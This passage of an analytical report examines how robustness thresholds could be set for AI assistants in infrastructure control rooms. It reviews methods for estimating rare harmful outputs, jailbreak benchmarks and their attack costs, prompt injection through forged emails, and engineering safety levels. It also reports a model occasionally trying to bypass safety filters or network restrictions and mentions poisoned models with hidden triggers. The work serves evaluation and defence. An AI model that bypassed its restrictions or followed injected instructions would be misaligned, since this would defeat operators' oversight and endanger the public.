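Even then, a clean record gives limited reassurance, because an attacker can make as many attempts as the testers did. If the true success rate is the highest that n clean trials leave plausible, another n attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. For example, VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the success rate could still be 1.5%, and at that rate at least one of another 200 attempts would probably succeed.

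### Why sampling fails against an attacker

The rule of three assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tested ones, which is reasonable for storms and worn bearings. But an attacker looks for kinds of email that are missing from the tester's collection, and the rule doesn't apply to those.

The same problem affects figures from ordinary use. Anthropic reports that it detected Opus 5 trying to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored internally. This is useful evidence of how the model behaves on average in normal work, but the rate could be far higher on inputs designed to provoke such behaviour.

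A red team tries only some of the attacks possible within a budget b, so the success rate of its best attack is a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate W(b). If that attack works 30% of the time, W(b) is at least 30%, and a gate can refuse the model on that evidence alone. If no attack works, the test shows only that W(b) is at least zero, which is true of every model.

A failed attempt to break a system gives a lower bound on how much effort attackers with similar skill and access would need, because the people who tried needed more time than they had. Someone more skilled, luckier or better informed may need less.

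A large total of hours can be misleading, though. In Anthropic's first trial of its classifiers, the 3,000 hours averaged well under 33 per tester, and the fastest successful participant in the later public challenge needed roughly 33 hours. The two trials used different versions of the classifiers, so the first testers did not necessarily miss a working attack. But one persistent person may find an attack that hundreds of casual testers miss, so a red-team report should include the longest time any one tester spent as well as the total.

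### Importance sampling from an unsafe model

Researchers have recently found better ways to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to observe directly. These methods are useful because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same question thousands of times and then give a harmful answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

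Ten thousand answers to every question is expensive, so they used importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events. It works as follows:

1. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers.
2. They adjust the unsafe version, using a tenth of the questions, so that it often gives harmful answers but otherwise stays close to the original.
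3. They ask the unsafe version each question up to 1,000 times, and another model judges which answers are harmful.
4. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original was to write it, compared with the unsafe version.

If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing answer x, q(x) is the unsafe version's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from k answers is:

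Risk ≈ (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose 30% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and it is 3,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. The original's failure rate is then 0.3/3,000, or 1 in 10,000. If testers sampled 500 answers from each version, they would see about 150 harmful ones from the unsafe version and probably none from the original.

The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, direct sampling used 10,000 answers per question, so it could not confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left questions for which it found no harmful answer out of the comparison. Their estimates of one in several million depend on the mathematics and have not been checked directly.

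The method also assumes that the unsafe version can give every harmful answer that the original can. If the original has a kind of failure that the unsafe version very rarely shows, the estimate will probably be too low, and the testers would have no sign of the error. They also need access to the model's parameters, which a utility renting a model over the internet doesn't have. The judge can make mistakes. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering, while a control-room assistant would read many documents and take several steps.

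The most important limitation for a gate is that the result applies to one fixed question. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the questions without trying to craft an attack, the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A low estimate for one wording therefore gives almost no assurance of safety against someone who can choose a different wording.

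### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a sample

Engineers who design flood defences have a similar problem when they estimate a once-in-a-century flood from 30 years of river levels. They fit a curve to the highest levels on record and extend it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applied the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to language models. The researchers estimated the risk for each question in a sample, studied how the highest risks grew with sample size, and forecast the highest risk among many more questions. Their forecasts held for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

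Angell and colleagues point out that, to save computing, this work used the chance of one particular harmful answer as a stand-in for the chance of any harmful answer. Importance sampling makes it practical to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, so they combined it with this work's method.

Let F(t) be the share of questions whose risk is no higher than t. If n new questions come from the same distribution, then:

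P(at least one has a risk above t) = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

The repeated-attempts formula also applies to questions. If one question in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, a set of 1,000 new questions has a 63% chance of including at least one such question, and a set of 5,000 has a chance of over 99%.

Angell and colleagues tested this on 7,725 reworded questions. They used 30% of the questions to accurately predict the risks in the other 70%. But this was a fairly easy test, because the larger set was less than three times the size of the smaller one, and the random split meant that different wordings of the same question could appear in both.

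Extrapolation also assumes that risk rises smoothly from ordinary cases to extreme ones. This assumption fails for the first of the two assistants compared earlier, the one with a single dangerous phrase. A sample without the phrase contains no sign of anything worse, so the curve would predict a safe system. A poisoned model with a secret trigger would wrongly appear safe for the same reason.

The method can cover attackers who all use a known automated attack that generates inputs at random, because testers can sample from that attack and extrapolate. It does not cover an attacker who invents a different attack.

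### Probabilistic bounds

An estimate can be wrong by an unknown amount, so a regulator might prefer a bound, a value that the true rate will not exceed or will not fall below. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes such bounds for the chance that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934, gives both a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in n trials, its upper bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is slightly higher than the 3/n given by the rule of three because the interval allows for error on both sides. The lower bound is zero until a trial fails, however many trials are run.

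The new method improves the lower bound. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible answers form a tree in which each branch has a known probability. The method first searches the branches that seem likely to lead to harm. Once part of an answer is harmful, every continuation of it also counts as harmful, so the method adds the probability of that whole branch to a running total. The total can never exceed the true rate, because it only includes harmful answers the model can produce. If the search misses many of those answers, the bound is still valid but less useful.

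Nazeri and colleagues tested this on three small open-weight models, with a budget of 1,000 tokens for each result. In one experiment, they asked Llama-3.2-3B a question about robbing banks. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and put the rate of harmful answers between zero and 10%. The new method raised the lower bound to about 1 in 750,000, but the upper bound was still about 75,000 times as high.

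Testers could narrow that range with a larger budget, but a lower bound is less useful for deciding whether to connect a model, because it can prove that the model is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough. Passing a model requires an upper bound, and for that Nazeri and colleagues still rely on ordinary sampling. The bounds also depend on the program or person that decides which answers are harmful. Three of the four experiments used a short list of forbidden words.

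Their method holds the prompt fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who changes it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) let the prompt vary in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate prompts from random numbers by a fixed procedure, so every prompt has a definite probability. To reach rare failures, they keep the worst responses, generate more prompts similar to those that caused them, and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the responses at each of three stages and a fifth of the last group counts as failures, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

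This method needs no access to a model's parameters, so they could apply it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as to ten open-weight models. Sometimes 200 responses were enough. The failures they studied were extremely long answers and, for the open-weight models, endless repetition. Even these failures matter, because an assistant stuck on an endless answer during a storm is unavailable to its operators.

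The failure rates varied a lot between models and between ways of generating the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe them as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures happen in use. They also explain that ordinary red-teaming cannot supply such rates because it deliberately concentrates on inputs that cause failures. This shows how a model fails but not how common those inputs are.

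| Method | Models tested | What it gives | An attacker who chooses the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance sampling | Five small open-weight models | Estimated risk for one question | Not covered |
| Extrapolation from extremes | Small open-weight models, in the combined version | Highest risk among many new questions | Covered only if he draws from the tested distribution |
| Search of possible answers | Three small open-weight models | A lower bound for one prompt | Not covered |
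| Sampling in stages | Ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Estimated risk over a defined set of prompts | Not covered |

These methods make the average case much easier to measure, including its rare failures, which matter for a system that handles millions of inputs. But measuring the worst case still depends on searching for attacks, and nobody can show that such a search is complete.

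### The NIST proof

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, the proof is by Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's vocabulary of attacks, and appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. The theorem is narrower than the interpretation in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), which took it to mean that some prompt will always make an AI ignore its rules.

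*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The paper considers a policy that blocks some prompts. A "checker" takes a statement about those prompts and a proposed proof, and accepts the proof only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. The main theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement that it can't confirm with any proof.

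The statement he uses is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt. The argument runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden request by adding a harmless sentence.
2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
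3. Suppose that the checker could confirm it for one of them. A program could then go through all prompts and all proofs until the checker confirmed the statement, and output that prompt.
4. This program would be short. It needs to store the number n, which takes only about 20 bits when n is a million, and the rest of it stays the same length. For large n, it is shorter than n.
5. A program shorter than n would then output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never confirms the statement.

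The unprovable statement is about how briefly a program can describe a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or gets past a filter, and the prompts in question are ones that the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes directly from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this needs a further step that the proof doesn't contain. The theorem would also apply to a filter that blocked every prompt, even though no prompt could evade it.

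A useful filter can't block everything, and his practical conclusion is probably right for chatbots. He lists many ways in which ambiguous language hides an attacker's intent, and the failure rates above also support this conclusion. But this evidence comes from experience, and someone who wants to know how robust a particular model is will learn more from it than from the theorem.

Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a tester could in principle try them all, but he points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to do so.

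The proof doesn't show how to find a prompt that works, or how hard it is to find one. Vassilev thinks that adding rules against newly discovered attacks makes this harder for attackers. A gate with a stated budget tests whether an attacker can find a working attack for, say, $100,000. Even if the proof had no gap, it would show only that an attack exists, not whether one can be found within that budget.

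### A narrow system with few permitted actions

The proof also leaves open what engineers can show about a system that can take only a few actions. Vassilev counts safety interlocks and approval steps as guardrails, so his theorem formally covers them too. But a checker may still be able to confirm everything that matters about a short list of actions, even if it cannot confirm every truth about every prompt.

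Suppose the control-room assistant may propose opening or closing only 40 named breakers, and separate software rejects anything else. An attacker's prompt can then produce only one of 80 orders, or no order. Engineers could simulate each order under 1,000 grid conditions, which takes 80,000 calculations. If no order causes a serious failure, the engineers have an upper bound, for every possible prompt, on the harm a single order can do under those conditions.

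*The Alignment Trap* (2025) is extremely pessimistic about proving AI systems safe, but one way out it proposes is to limit what a system can express so that checking it becomes feasible.

The bound weakens as the assistant's authority grows. There are 512,000 possible series of three orders and about 262 billion of six, so engineers would have to limit how many orders could go through before someone reviewed the state of the grid. The 1,000 conditions might also leave out one in which a permitted order would cause harm. The bound covers only physical harm from permitted orders, not the lost time or delayed repairs that unnecessary orders cause.

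### Certificates for small changes to the input

For some simpler models, mathematicians can prove a worst-case result about the input as well. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave one of the best-known methods. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation s and the most common answer wins with probability p, no change to the input smaller than r can alter the answer:

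r = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and p must be above one half. For example, a model might use a transformer's temperature readings to predict whether it will fail. If the noise is 2°C and the model classifies 97.7% of the noisy copies as "failing", then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and r is about 4°C. An attacker who alters the readings by less than 4°C in total (measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes) can't hide the fault, however he distributes the changes.

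Estimating p by sampling doesn't bring back the earlier problem, because the defender chooses the noise and the attacker can't influence it. The mathematics then extends the result to every small change, including ones nobody tested.

These certificates cover only small changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images against changes of total size up to 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, which is a modest change to a whole photograph. An attacker who controls a temperature sensor can report a reading 30°C too low, a far larger change than the certificate covers. A separate check for implausible jumps might catch this, and the two defences would work quite well together.

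Free text has no suitable measure of how large a change is. Adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, and two emails with no sentence in common can contain the same request. A certificate that covered all changes of a few words would have to guarantee the same answer to opposite instructions, and it would still not cover most rephrasings of an attack.

Researchers have produced certificates for text by restricting what the attacker may do. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace any word with one from a fixed list of similar words. They trained small models that provably classified 75% of film reviews correctly under every combination of these replacements. Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, let the attacker add a limited number of tokens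 to a harmful request. Their filter deletes tokens from the prompt in turn and blocks the prompt if any shortened version looks harmful, so a short addition cannot disguise a request that the filter would otherwise recognise.

Nazeri and colleagues note that large language models are also harder to certify because their inputs and outputs are enormous and they produce text one random step at a time, which existing verification methods do not handle well. Even a faster method would have to assume a limit on what the attacker can write, but someone who emails a control room can replace every word and make the message as long as they like.

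## How a threshold could be set

No test can show that a model will resist every email an attacker might write, so a threshold has to require something weaker than proof. A regulator could set a maximum failure rate, as xAI did with its limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries. It could set a minimum attack cost, so that a model passes if testers cannot find a working attack for less than, say, $100,000. Or it could require robustness to match a named baseline, as Anthropic does in promising classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. The choice matters because developers will work on whatever the threshold measures, and some of that work will improve the score without making the model much safer.

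### A maximum failure rate

A maximum failure rate rewards a developer for stopping more of the attacks in the test. It is easy to explain, and a buyer can use it to compare two models.

The simplest way to game a robustness threshold is to sell a model that refuses nearly everything, because a control-room assistant that never proposes a switching order can't propose a wrong one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that guards against this by scoring refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones. A threshold for control-room assistants would similarly need to include a minimum rate of useful proposals.

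A supplier can also choose a favourable test. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* gives attack success rates for 15 models. The rates ranged from about 2% to 65% when the attacker could send only one message, and from about 8% to 88% when the attacker could continue the conversation. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and a fast version of Grok 4.1 rose by more than 54 percentage points in the longer conversations, while those for three Amazon models fell. If a rule required a rate below 20% without specifying the test, each supplier could use whichever test suited its model.

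*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, acknowledges that less visible choices, unrelated to the attacks, could also influence earlier results. This made it hard to distinguish a robust system from a lenient evaluation. MLCommons measures a "Resilience Gap", the drop in a system's safety score when someone attacks it. That would be a poor threshold by itself, because a system that already scores badly without an attack can only have a small gap.

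### A minimum attack cost

A failure rate can also fail to show how hard the attacker had to work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two models asked for a defamatory article. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth attempt, so a test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% failure rate. The paper proposes measuring the attacker's effort instead, as cryptographers do with the "work factor", the amount of computation it takes to break a code.

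They ran three automated attacks on ten fairly small models and counted the operations each attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Some of the results, in trillions of operations per request, were:

| Model | Cheapest attack | Most expensive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | Never reached half |
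| The same, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 189.0 |

Under the cheapest attack, which a sensible attacker would use, the larger Qwen2.5 model was less than three times as hard to break as the smaller one. A developer who reported only the most expensive attack could claim it was 20 times as hard. A cost threshold therefore has to apply to the cheapest known attack, and testers have to keep looking for cheaper ones.

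Much of that twentyfold difference probably reflects the larger model's size rather than better security. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so it takes roughly 14 times as much computation to run, and the compute-intensive attack runs it more than a hundred times at each step. Counting operations therefore makes a model look more secure just because it takes more computation to run.

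Extra safety training increased the compute needed for the least compute-intensive attack on Qwen3 by about 16%, but it also raised the success rate of the most compute-intensive attack within ten steps from 36% of requests to 67%. None of these attacks needs enough compute to deter anyone, since even 400 trillion operations take a modern AI chip only a few seconds.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than to achieve perfect robustness. This aim suits infrastructure quite well because the regulator must then decide which attackers to deter. A gang that expects a $1 million ransom may be willing to spend $100,000 on an attack, and a hostile government might spend far more.

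The main weakness of setting the threshold in money is that only the first attacker has to pay. Once that attacker publishes a working attack, others can copy it for almost nothing. Measuring time instead of money doesn't solve this. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team has tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic, treats the time it takes to break a model as a fairly rough measure.

### Parity with a named baseline

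Under a parity threshold, a model passes if it is at least as robust as some other model or set of defences. This avoids having to decide how much robustness is enough, and the comparison shows that the requirement is achievable. Parity rewards developers of less robust models for catching up but gives the leaders no reason to improve.

The easiest way to game parity is to choose a weak baseline. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the American research nonprofit FAR.AI, objects that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. This comparison can show that the model has improved, but not that it is secure or as good as its competitors. FAR.AI instead bases its minimum on defences that several developers already use, and suggests that governments could require this minimum when they buy AI.

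The most robust language model on the market may still not be robust enough to operate a breaker. An American appeals court made a similar point in 1932, in a case about two tugs that had lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio on which to hear the storm warnings, and few tug companies supplied one. The court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

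### The FAR.AI Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard and reports the first results. The standard uses parity to choose the attacks, a failure rate to decide which attacks count, and a cost to compare the models. A model does not meet the standard if any of these readily available attacks works reliably against it.

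The testers began with 67 known techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The testers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

They tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, or 54 of 72. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They repeated this with 24 requests per domain, and used all 72 only where an attack had passed both rounds.

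| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The expert's attacks were universal far more often than the random ones, even though the expert had not tailored them to particular models. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. A threshold based only on random attacks would therefore be a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do to a weak model.

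The results also show the problem with comparing a model to its predecessor. In biology, ten expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The 75% criterion makes sense when someone needs many answers to build a weapon. But a developer could game it by reducing every jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 70%, which would pass even though a user could still get most of the answers. In a control room, even an attack that works 5% of the time would be serious, because a single wrong switching order may do the damage.

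Grading errors also make a threshold harder to set. Timm and colleagues used automated graders and checked them against human labels on 600 responses. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. The misses can't have been that even, since ten jailbreaks did qualify as universal against Grok 4.3. Still, they weaken the evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have no universal jailbreaks in biology.

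Timm and colleagues reply that the errors do not affect comparisons between models. That seems right for a ranking, but the errors matter more when there is a fixed pass mark, because a lenient grader can turn a fail into a pass.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages. The testers divided what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

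A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who stops after finding one. The attacker tries each random attack on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and keeps the first that proves universal. Outside biology, this would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the eight-request check, the cost would be $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

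A dollar threshold means little without a definition of cost. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the average cost is $24 and the modelled cost is $206. FAR.AI's announcement misleadingly describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain, but the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

Both measures also depend on the price the developer charges for each query. A developer could double its model's attack cost by doubling its prices, without improving the safeguards. Calculating both measures with a standard price per query would prevent this.

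When testers find no universal jailbreak, they can't estimate the average cost of finding one by dividing their total cost by the number found, so they use the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, up to about 3 in 1,000 similar attacks might still be. At that rate, an attacker would have to test about 333 attacks on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues put this lower bound at $14,200 per domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

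They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This claim is too strong, because an attacker can be lucky. If 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, someone who tried up to 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one that worked, for less than a third of that amount.

The bound also depends on how many attacks the testers tried. If they had tried 10,000 without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high for the same model. A regulator using this method to support a $1 million threshold would need about 70 times as many failed attacks.

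### What the FAR.AI standard leaves out

The tests used only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they take far more resources to run, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

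The omission could matter a great deal. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 research in which adaptive attacks got past 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported failure rates near zero. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may do much better than those defences did, but their zeros against fixed attacks cannot establish that.

The tests also covered only chat. The attacker typed a message, sometimes followed by scripted replies, to a model that had no tools and controlled no equipment. These conditions are fairly similar to the threat in an automated laboratory but very different from the threat in a control room. A grid operator cannot learn from the FAR.AI results whether a forged maintenance report would lead the assistant to open the wrong breaker.

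The method would transfer better than the results. Testers could collect known prompt injections, combine them at random, plant them in realistic emails and count how many led to a wrong proposal. They would need a criterion other than 75%, and a grid expert to decide which proposals were wrong.

### Scoring the attacker

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment, has long had a way to grade attack cost without putting it in dollars. Evaluators give each attack points on five factors and add them up:

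| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months |
| Skill | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for closely guarded secrets |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for difficult access |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment |

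An attack that scores below 10 requires "basic" attack potential. A score of 10 to 13 means "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and 25 or more "beyond high". The easiest workable attack determines the product's grade.

Suppose a competent hacker, using public information and an ordinary laptop, could write an email that misleads the control-room assistant after two weeks' work. The attack would score 2 points for time, 3 for skill and perhaps 1 for access, since anyone can send an email but the utility may block the sender. With a total of 6, the assistant would not resist even a basic attacker. If the easiest attack instead took an expert two months and required a confidential plan of the network, it would score 7 for time, 6 for skill, 7 for knowledge and 1 for access. That total of 21 would mean the assistant resists attackers of moderate potential but not those of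 high potential.

These scores suit infrastructure better than a dollar figure alone because they separate what a utility can control from what it can't. A utility could make access harder by accepting emails only from verified senders. However, a supplier can gain up to 11 points by keeping its design secret, and one leak would remove them. An assistant built on an open-weight model would earn few of these points.

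The scores also rely on evaluators' judgement of how long an attack takes. This is easier to judge for smart cards, where laboratories have decades of experience, than for language models. Smart-card evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it. A gate for language models should probably keep the two scores separate as well, because a published prompt takes minutes to copy, however long it took to find.

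Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, has proposed a similar approach, which would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

### Safety integrity levels

None of these scores indicates how robust a grid's assistant ought to be. For that, safety engineers start from the harm they are willing to tolerate and work backwards. Their main standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high. It grades each function from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4:

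| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Pilz's *IEC 62061* shows that the machinery standard uses the same hourly bands for its three levels. The limits apply to the whole safety function, so a very reliable sensor cannot make up for a valve that sticks.

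IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) gives several methods for choosing a level. One common approach is to estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply that by the chance that each layer of protection fails. In an example from the engineering company ABB, a loss of cooling water could rupture a distillation column and start a fire. The existing layers reduce the likelihood to 1 in 10 million a year. Adding a safety system that fails 1 time in 100 reduces it to 1 in a billion.

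The failure bands in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware faults. The standard does not require software developers to prove a failure rate in the same way. It sets out design and testing methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels, because a software bug causes a failure every time the triggering input appears, rather than at random. A language model with a hidden weakness behaves more like buggy software than worn hardware. Engineers can still work backwards from harm, but they need to be careful about which probabilities they multiply.

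### A threshold for the control room

The same arithmetic can produce a threshold for the imaginary control room, using assumed figures. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 hostile messages a year, the operator who approves its proposals misses 1 wrong proposal in 10, and the interlock fails to block 1 wrong order in 100. Suppose also that the regulator will tolerate one serious event in 10,000 years, which is the US nuclear regulator's benchmark for damage to a reactor core.

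Let N be the number of hostile messages a year, m the share on which the model makes a dangerous proposal, a the share of those that the approver misses, i the share of the remaining orders that the interlock lets through, and T the tolerable number of events a year. Then:

N × m × a × i ≤ T

m ≤ T / (N × a × i) = 0.0001 / (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.0001

The model may therefore fail on at most 1 hostile message in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

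| Assumptions | Highest tolerable failure rate for the model | Clean trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| No approver | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| No approver and no interlock | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Approver, and an interlock that fails 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| The original assumptions, but one event in 1,000 years is tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

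A utility that moves to closed-loop control removes the approver, which makes the test ten times as long. At ten minutes a trial, it would take 50,000 hours. Improving the interlock tenfold cuts the test to a tenth of its length, and engineers know much more about testing interlocks than about testing language models.

A model must be considerably better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. A model that failed on exactly 1 message in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, while one that failed on 1 in 100,000 would have a 74% chance. Testers could allow a single failure, but they would then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

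Current models probably fall far short of the 1 in 10,000 threshold, although nobody has published a test of quite this kind. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are 140 and 570 times the threshold, but they are for a different kind of attack. The browser test of Claude Opus 5 is more relevant because it used prompt injection. Its rate was about 0.13% per attempt, assuming all targets were equally vulnerable, which is 13 times the threshold.

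### When the barriers fail together

The calculation multiplies the failure rates of the approver and the interlock, which is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose both rely on the same sensor, and any false reading that defeats the interlock also misleads the approver. The interlock still fails 1 time in 100, but the approver now catches none of those failures, so the model's limit falls to 1 in 100,000, the same as it would be without an approver.

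Engineers allow for shared failures with a factor called β, the share of a component's failures that also affect its backup. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the full formulas for redundant equipment. In a simplified form, if each of two components fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two components each fail 1 time in 100 (p = 0.01) and their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If 10% of each component's failures come from a cause that makes both fail (β = 10%), both fail about 1 time in 900, almost entirely because of these shared failures.

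Engineers estimate β from experience with causes such as heat, corrosion and bad maintenance. That experience is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker looks for the shared weakness on purpose. He might choose a harmful order that no rule in the interlock forbids. The interlock fails every time against such an order, so only the model and the approver can stop it.

### When the attacker adapts

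The calculation also treats the model's failure rate on hostile messages as fixed, like the failure rate of a relay, but an adaptive attacker can raise it. Suppose the assistant completes 30,000 trials without a failure, and an attacker then finds a phrase that none of the trials included and that produces a dangerous proposal 90% of the time. If the approver and interlock perform as assumed, one email has a 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.09% chance of causing a serious event, which is nine times the risk the regulator was willing to tolerate in a year.

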